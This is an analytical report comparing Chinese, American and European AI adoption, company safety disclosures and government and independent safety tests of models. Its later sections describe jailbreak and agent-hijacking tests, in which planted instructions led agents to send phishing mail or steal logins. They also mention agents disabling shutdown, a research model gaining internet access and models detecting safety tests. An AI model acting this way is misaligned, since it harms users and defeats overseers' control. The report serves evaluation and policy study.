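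The user figures come from the St. Louis branch of the US Federal Reserve, China's internet registry and the EU's statistical office, Eurostat. The Chinese figure covers the whole population, including infants and the very old, so comparing it with the American one doesn't support China Innovation Watch's conclusion that China is behind on adoption. Roughly two-thirds of Chinese people are of working age. If all 602 million Chinese users were in that group, about 64% of it would be using AI, more than in the United States. Some users are schoolchildren or pensioners, so the true share is lower and could be above or below the American one. The Wire China says that the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, and that open models make use harder to track because people can run them privately.

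Surveys of businesses differ even more. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The consulting firm McKinsey found that 88% of organisations worldwide did, but it surveyed about 2,000 people and counted any use in any department. IDC's 47.5% covers only Chinese industrial firms. These differences make the three figures unsuitable for ranking Europe, China and the world. On a measure closer to output, only 6% of organisations in McKinsey's survey traced more than 5% of their operating profit to AI.

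### Public trust

In the 2025 Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Yet Americans are not far behind in adoption, according to the user figures. Many people evidently use AI despite distrusting it, perhaps because their employer expects it.

National philosophy may not explain the difference in trust either. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that 57% of respondents in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People who have seen technology make them richer may expect more of it. Respondents in China may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. "Trust" could mean believing that AI works, that it is safe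 or that someone competent is in charge of it.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI well. The median share who trusted the EU was 53%, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Most respondents have probably never read any of the three governments' rules, so these figures measure reputation rather than the quality of the rules. Public opinion is also a poor guide to policy, since Pew found half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, yet their government has resisted binding rules.

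### Why cheap, open models spread

A low price matters most for routine work. China Innovation Watch estimates that DeepSeek V3.2 costs about one twenty-fifth as much to run as GPT-5.4. At that ratio, a company that spends $100,000 a month on GPT-5.4 would pay $4,000 for DeepSeek, and jobs that were too expensive to automate, such as summarising every customer call, would become worthwhile.

Open weights remove other obstacles. A firm can download a model without signing a contract, train it further on its own records and run it on its own servers, so customer data stays within the firm. It can also keep using that model if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. The State Council's plan calls for open-source projects with international influence and for universities to give students credit for contributing to them.

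It is less clear whether developers open their models because the state wants them to. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, that openness was mostly a commercial choice and that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so growth depends on foreign customers, and free downloads are a cheap way to attract them. But in July Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on exports of advanced models, which suggests that the government has aims other than the widest possible adoption.

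### American firms and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

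- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
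- Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

The companies' own reasons are mostly about money. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", and Anysphere said Composer 2 matched leading American systems at a lower cost, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 does the simpler work and Anthropic's Fable does only the hardest. He found this mixture both cheaper and much better than using Anthropic's models alone, according to 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. In Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026), an executive at the software company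 SmartBear also cited faster responses and less risk that an AI laboratory will launch a competing product.

The chairs reached five findings:

1. American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track.
2. Firms choose them for their cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and no American open model matches the combination.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.
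4. Beijing backs open models deliberately, to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to cash in.
5. The security risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss them.

On the first finding, the report says Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But many downloads come from students and hobbyists who try a model once, and Kulp found in August that open-weight models of any nationality were still far from the norm in large companies. The second finding is better supported because the firms' own explanations agree with it. In the independent ranking the chairs cite, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

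The fourth finding matters most for an adoption strategy, and the evidence for it is mixed. The chairs quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. This suggests an intention to create dependence. But Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid Chinese developers nothing. DoorDash estimated that it could take up to six months to replace one deeply embedded model, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Huawei's telecoms equipment, the chairs' main comparison, took years and billions of dollars to remove.

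The chairs recommend an American programme for open models, labels that show which model a product uses, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to ignore security whenever a model is cheap enough.

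Ding's theory gives a different reason to hesitate over restrictions. If the gains from AI go to the country that uses it, then a Chinese model that answers Airbnb's customers makes the American economy more productive, and Alibaba receives no payment. A ban would give up some of that gain to reduce the risk of dependence and hidden flaws. That may be worthwhile in a power station, where a flaw could be disastrous, but the case is much weaker for a customer service chatbot.

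## What companies disclose and promise about safety

A company that builds on someone else's model, as Airbnb does with Qwen, relies on the developer's safety work. It mostly cannot inspect that work, so it has to judge it from what the developer publishes and promises.

Doing safety work, publishing the results and being bound by a safety promise are different things. Suppose a developer spends a month testing whether its new model could help someone make a nerve agent. If it keeps the results to itself, outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that tested nothing. If it publishes alarming results and launches the model anyway, it has been open but not careful. It is bound by a safety promise only if someone can penalize it for breaking the promise, and even then the promise may be too vague to break.

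The main studies each capture only part of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers all three, but its reviewers rely heavily on what companies publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked only at whether companies published safety test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the wording of companies' promises but did not check whether the companies kept them.

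### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts read a file of evidence on each company and gave the company a letter grade in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

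| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66, C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28, C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01, C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32, D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88, D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
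| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87, D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65, F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47, F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33, F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of much more capable AI, was the weakest domain, and six of the nine companies failed it.

The three companies that failed overall were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem and not a regional one. The failures support that conclusion, but American companies took the top four places, and the five American companies average 1.78 against 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. Nationality is some guide to a developer's likely grade, but individual companies differ more than the national averages do. The gap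 between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between those averages, and xAI finished behind two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

xAI's failure is also not a matter of missing paperwork. It had published a safety framework, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

### Silence and danger

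Companies may lose more marks in an index of this kind for publishing little than for being unsafe. A Chinese developer can test a chatbot thoroughly and send the results to the CAC, as the filing rules require, without posting anything on its website. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain, where long public system cards in English are now normal, and they may expect the same from a company in Hangzhou that answers to a different regulator.

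Some details of the index support this objection. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey that the institute sent every company, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Those four include all three companies that failed. Two of the indicators under information sharing are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and neither makes a model safer. The Chinese companies also did relatively well on current harms, the domain based partly on benchmark tests of the models, with Z.ai and Alibaba scoring above Meta. They failed risk assessment, where a reviewer has to see the company's own evaluations.

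But private testing doesn't help customers decide whether to trust a model. State supervision doesn't make up for this, because the CAC's filing rules barely cover dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment, so the reviewers seem to have given the companies some credit for rules they had to follow anyway. The companies could also describe unpublished work in the survey. Z.ai did, but it scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba.

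An F for risk assessment is therefore good evidence that a company hasn't shown outsiders how it looks for dangerous capabilities, but weaker evidence that it doesn't look for them.

Another problem, according to Axios, is that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. A panel of economists would probably have been less severe about existential safety. The choice of reviewers seems less likely to have changed the ranking, since they applied the same worries to all nine companies.

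The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect what companies did in the second half of the year.

### The count of 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis asked the narrower question of how often Chinese developers publish any safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

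For 31 of the releases, or 3.6%, it found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had such a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no matching result.

The 3.6% probably makes Chinese developers look more careless than they are with their best models. The nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, so most cannot be flagships, and a minor variant of an older model needs less testing than a new frontier model. The timing is more worrying, because in 22 of the 31 cases the result appeared only after people could already use the model. China Economic Review notes that companies could also have run tests and kept them private.

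Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count for American or European developers, so the figure can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than others. The index's grades for information sharing suggest that they disclose less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a count that included every small model from Google or Meta might also show little disclosure.

### Twelve safety frameworks

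After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

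By these criteria, a good framework works as a set of if-then rules. The company states how much risk it will accept, then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard of protection that it must meet once the sign appears. In an invented example, if a model helps novices through more than a fifth of the steps in making a virus, filters must block 99.9% of such requests, and development stops if they can't.

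The companies' actual frameworks are much looser. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On important steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

The scores are low partly because of the standard used. Aviation learned from decades of accidents, while nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the probability of losing control of an AI system. This is less of an excuse for the low governance scores, where the best available practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Banks have long had chief risk officers and internal audit, but only Anthropic documented a role resembling a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored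 zero on internal audit.

The study does not compare the three regions. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no full published framework to score, and they still had none when the institute graded them half a year later. Several American companies have since published fuller frameworks.

Companies' safety frameworks are becoming less voluntary. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's transparency act allows fines when a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The possibility of fines gives the promises some force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because a promise to "consider" stopping at a stated test score is much harder to break than a promise to stop.

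### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The institute had told the company in July to publish a safety framework, and the summary is at least a large part of one.

DeepSeek's policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's code of practice has almost the same list, and "systemic risk" is the AI Act's term. Political content, which dominates the CAC's filing rules, is not one of the four. DeepSeek is using the laboratories' meaning of safety here, alongside the official Chinese one that it has to follow. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy also refers to red lines from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This reference is clearer evidence of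 the Chinese frontier-risk community's influence than anything in TC260's framework.

DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The difference between the first two matters most for deception. The company considers a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so a different risk from one that can and tends to, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

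Staff then place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. They do this separately for each risk area because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be among the best at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
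| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Approval by the ethics committee, and a red-line analysis that documents a safety margin |

The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

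A model approved for DeepSeek's website or programming interface needs a separate approval before its weights can be released. Staff test open-weight candidates in all four areas without the service's filters, so a model could pass the tests for the hosted service but fail those for open weights.

The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change even when its abilities don't. Suppose the strongest open-weight model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 80. A DeepSeek candidate that solves 70 is L2 for cyberattacks and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that solves 75, DeepSeek's candidate drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

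The rule has a sensible rationale, since attackers who can already download a stronger model gain little from a weaker one. But if every open-weight developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to approve. Stelling and colleagues had raised this concern about the earlier frameworks, several of which also measure risk against competitors.

The strictest tier may also seldom apply. In CAISI's tests in April, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved fewer than half as many hacking puzzles as GPT-5.5, so on that measure DeepSeek's best model would have been far below L3. The tier will matter if DeepSeek catches up or if its models are unusually strong in a particular area.

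DeepSeek's ethics committee, which approves L2 and L3 releases, has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, but the committee that makes the final decision includes people from the teams that build and sell the models, and no outsider has a guaranteed seat on it.

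No one outside the company enforces the policy either. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek calls it an internal framework. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. Outsiders will be able to check only one requirement, that future model cards state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy is days old, so the company has no record of following it yet.

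### Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot

Like DeepSeek, Tencent changed its practice in late 2026. It launched its Hy4 model on 4 November and said that the weights and system cards would follow within days (Tencent, 2026). The 81-page system card includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties, which no major Chinese AI company had published before, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that Tencent also limited the model's cybersecurity training data to reduce the risk of misuse.

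Outside evaluation is a bigger step than publishing 81 pages, since a company can choose, run and mark all the tests in a long document itself. The timing was less impressive, because Tencent planned to release the card after the launch, as happened with most of the 31 results that SemiAnalysis found. That would be too late under California's act.

Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release lets a developer watch how people use the first release before it publishes more. The developer can't take back anything already downloaded, so staging helps only if the early releases are less dangerous than the later ones, or if the developer will stop when something goes wrong.

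Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at cyberattacks. For an open-weight developer, this makes more sense than adding a filter, because the limit is part of the weights. But it also gives defenders a weaker tool, and someone with enough data and computing power may be able to train the missing skill back in.

Thorbecke sees these releases as a sign that leading Chinese companies are getting more serious about safety, as well as DeepSeek's decision to commission an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. She credits debates abroad and growing pressure at home, including the planned AI legislation. That is plausible, and it is unlikely to be a coincidence that several companies acted within weeks of one another. But their motives may be mixed. Thorbecke also cites Alibaba's decision to keep its most powerful model closed, and a closed model is easier to charge for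 as well as easier to control.

These cases are too recent to appear in either the index or the SemiAnalysis count, so both reflect Chinese practice before the change. Even if they were counted, a few flagship releases would barely change a percentage calculated over 857 models.

### American promises and American pauses

The leading American companies disclose far more than their Chinese competitors, but they have weakened some of their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. The institute found that by June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

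The Future of Life Institute quotes Russell, one of the reviewers, as saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is stronger than the index's own finding, which is only that the companies gave themselves more leeway.

The companies' reasoning is again the race argument. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted well-funded developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. They did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Nobody was organising a joint pause, so their promises to stop if everyone else did had little practical value.

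OpenAI then paused some of its work without waiting for anyone else. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, according to 刘. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data, so delaying it delays every later stage.

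So the companies did more in the autumn than their revised promises required, and there were more pauses than someone who had read only the frameworks would have expected. This is awkward for the index, because it can grade promises and disclosure more easily than conduct.

The pauses are still a poor substitute for the old pledges. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days and followed an incident, whereas the pledges were supposed to stop development before a model became dangerous. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. The institute had criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. DeepSeek's committee has no outside members, but it at least has a defined power to refuse.

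However, that power covers the release of weights, while the American pauses affected training. The difference matters for loss of control, because a model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

### Mistral and the European code

Mistral came last in the index, and the institute calls this "European dissonance", since the EU leads in regulating AI safety.

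Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which commits it to writing a safety framework for any model that poses systemic risk. But the index gave Mistral an F in five of six domains, and its first recommendation to the company was to publish a full safety framework.

Mistral could have kept its promises and still earned those grades. Stelling and colleagues note that the code requires signatories to supply their frameworks to the AI Office, while California's act requires large developers to publish theirs. If Mistral gave EU officials a thorough framework, the reviewers would not have seen it. Signing the code counts as one indicator out of 37. The same problem affects Chinese companies, which send their test results to the CAC. Developers under Californian law will tend to score better on an index of public documents, because that law requires them to publish.

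Secrecy only partly explains Mistral's grade. The company also failed the current harms domain, which includes safety benchmarks, and the institute told it to improve its weak benchmark results. The reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, but Meta, which also released open weights, scored four times as high. Mistral also said that businesses using its weights can build in the safety controls their own situation requires. Those controls protect only the business's own copy, and a criminal can download another without them. Mistral's other argument was that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This has some force, since independent researchers can study a downloaded model much more closely than one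 they reach through a website. DeepSeek, however, treats openness as a reason for more caution and requires extra testing before it publishes weights.

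## How models respond to misuse, hijacking and shutdown

Outsiders who want to check a developer's promises can test the model itself. Most tests of Chinese and American models measure one of four properties:

| Property | Source of the danger | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | A user who asks openly | Harmful requests the model declines |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | A user who disguises the request | Harmful requests it still declines when the tester adds a jailbreak |
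| Resistance to agent hijacking | Someone who plants instructions in material the agent reads | Attacks that fail to divert the agent from its task |
| Acceptance of shutdown | The model | Runs in which the model lets the shutdown happen |

A model can refuse misuse, resist hijacking or accept shutdown without doing the other two. An agent that manages a company's email might refuse every request for malware, even disguised ones, but follow instructions in an incoming email to send the payroll file to a stranger. Another agent might ignore all such instructions but disable the program that should switch it off.

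A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first two properties, so careful testers also count how often a model refuses harmless questions. The biosecurity group SecureBio does this with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts until early November 2026, when its score jumped to 57%. Most models' scores barely changed that month, but the jump shows that a published refusal rate can go out of date within weeks.

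### CAISI's 2025 test of DeepSeek

The best-known comparison dates from September 2025, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

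Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details, all in a simulated environment.

The jailbreak result is easier to interpret than the hijacking result, which is given only as a ratio. A ratio of 12 could mean that attacks worked 60% of the time against DeepSeek and 5% against the American models, or 6% and 0.5%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing a model. But both results pointed the same way, and the gap in the jailbreak test was too large to be explained by a few odd prompts.

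### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it that June.

For the hijacking test, CAISI put each model in charge of a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. From 31 publicly known attacks, it chose the one that worked best against each model for each combination of the four malicious tasks and three hiding places, and then used it in new scenarios. None of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

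Developers can train models to resist publicly known attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new ones for each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking the other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

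CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an obviously malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved writing working attack code for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. CAISI did not state a malicious purpose in these tasks. The model could take up to 300 turns on each, and it never refused.

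It is debatable whether a model should refuse such tasks. Security teams write attack code to learn which flaws to fix first, and a model that always refused could not help them with this. But a criminal can also leave the malicious purpose out of a request, so a safeguard that responds mainly to stated intentions will stop only careless criminals.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were weakest on biology. The model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would still have counted against it.

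The 94% from 2025 and these results come from different companies and different sets of questions, so they don't show that Chinese safeguards as a whole have improved enormously. CAISI tested newer DeepSeek and Moonshot models alongside GLM-5.2 and found them less robust than GLM-5.2 against both jailbreaks and hijacking, so at least part of the change is due to Z.ai's own work.

Two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a stronger Chinese model. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying to write attack code or attack a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed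 the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The danger from a missing refusal depends on what the model can do. Kimi K3 readily helped with cyberattacks, but it was less capable than the strongest models. It failed in all 41 tasks to write code that gave an attacker full control of the target, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. There is still reason for concern, because many small businesses, like the simulated network, have no defenders, and each new Chinese model has been better at this work than the last. Moonshot's later decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at cyberattacks makes more sense given this risk, since refusals had not provided enough protection.

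### Filters on one side only

CAISI tested Chinese and American safeguards in different set-ups. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models in that assessment and ran them on its own servers without external filters. For the tests of hijacking and refusals, it used the American models through cloud services, as an ordinary customer would, with their providers' system-level safeguards switched on.

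Suppose an American and a Chinese developer train their models equally well, so that each model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests (the numbers here are invented). The American company's filter then blocks 27 of the other 30. A tester using CAISI's set-up would record 3 harmful answers from the American product and 30 from the Chinese one, and the filter would account for the whole difference.

Filters can also hide a weakness in a closed model. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, with and without the system-level filters for biology. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused all the requests in one misuse test. When OpenAI switched the filters off, an early version rarely refused, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A tester with only a customer's access would have missed this weakness. After SecureBio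 reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

The best measurement of a Chinese developer's filters comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. It covers a newer version of the model CAISI had tested in April, with and without what Concordia calls guardrails. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk, and helped most in biology. DeepSeek's hosted service is evidently a good deal safer than its bare weights, so testing only the weights understates the safety of the service.

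CAISI's report warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Testing the weights without the companies' filters still makes sense, because someone planning an attack would run them that way, and a company that hosts Qwen itself, as Airbnb does, has to supply its own filters. CAISI did not test models whose trained refusals an attacker had also removed.

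So CAISI's comparison is a fair guide to which products are easiest to misuse, but a poor one to which country's developers train their models more carefully. Still, GLM-5.2's acceptance of all ten attack-code tasks reflects the model's own behavior, regardless of how filters affected the American results.

To measure how far models could get through the simulated network, testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, because a refusal would have made them look less skilled than they are. The figures therefore don't show whether an American model, as sold, would have refused the task.

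### The interests of government testers

CAISI has a stake in the result. It is part of the Commerce Department, and Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for "malign foreign influence". When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A finding that DeepSeek's models were harder to misuse than OpenAI's would have embarrassed the department.

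I would not infer from this that the numbers are wrong.

CAISI's interest in seeing Chinese models fail probably shows mainly in which questions it asks and how officials announce the answers. The GLM-5.2 assessment reports several results favorable to a Chinese company. UK AISI, which put its name to the Kimi K3 study, also has less reason than CAISI to want Chinese models to fail. But CAISI keeps its hijacking and refusal tests private, so nobody else can rerun them.

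Testers who don't share CAISI's stake in the results have found much the same pattern. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Beijing-based Concordia monitored 15 developers' models in the third quarter of 2025 and tried 31 jailbreak methods on them. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

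The Chinese government's testers have the opposite interest. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) sits under the industry ministry, which wants Chinese AI to spread, and CAICT relies on companies to take part in its tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but has anonymised most of the results. Customers therefore usually cannot tell which models are unsafe.

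### ELBench: more refusals, weaker defences

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, seems at first to contradict CAISI. It tested nine models for use in schools, and includes a set of requests that a model should refuse and a set of 100 jailbreak-style prompts.

| Model | Country | Refused harmful requests | Resisted adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark | China | 99.7% | 72.8% |
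| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.7% | 43.0% |
| InnoSpark-235B | China | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 61.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 50.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 42.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 39.5% | 100% |

Four of the six Chinese models refused between 94.7% and 99.7% of the requests, while the three American models refused between 39.5% and 50.4%. The ranking was very different under adversarial prompts. GPT-5.4, which had refused the fewest requests, resisted every adversarial prompt, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had refused nearly all the requests, resisted fewer than half of the adversarial prompts.

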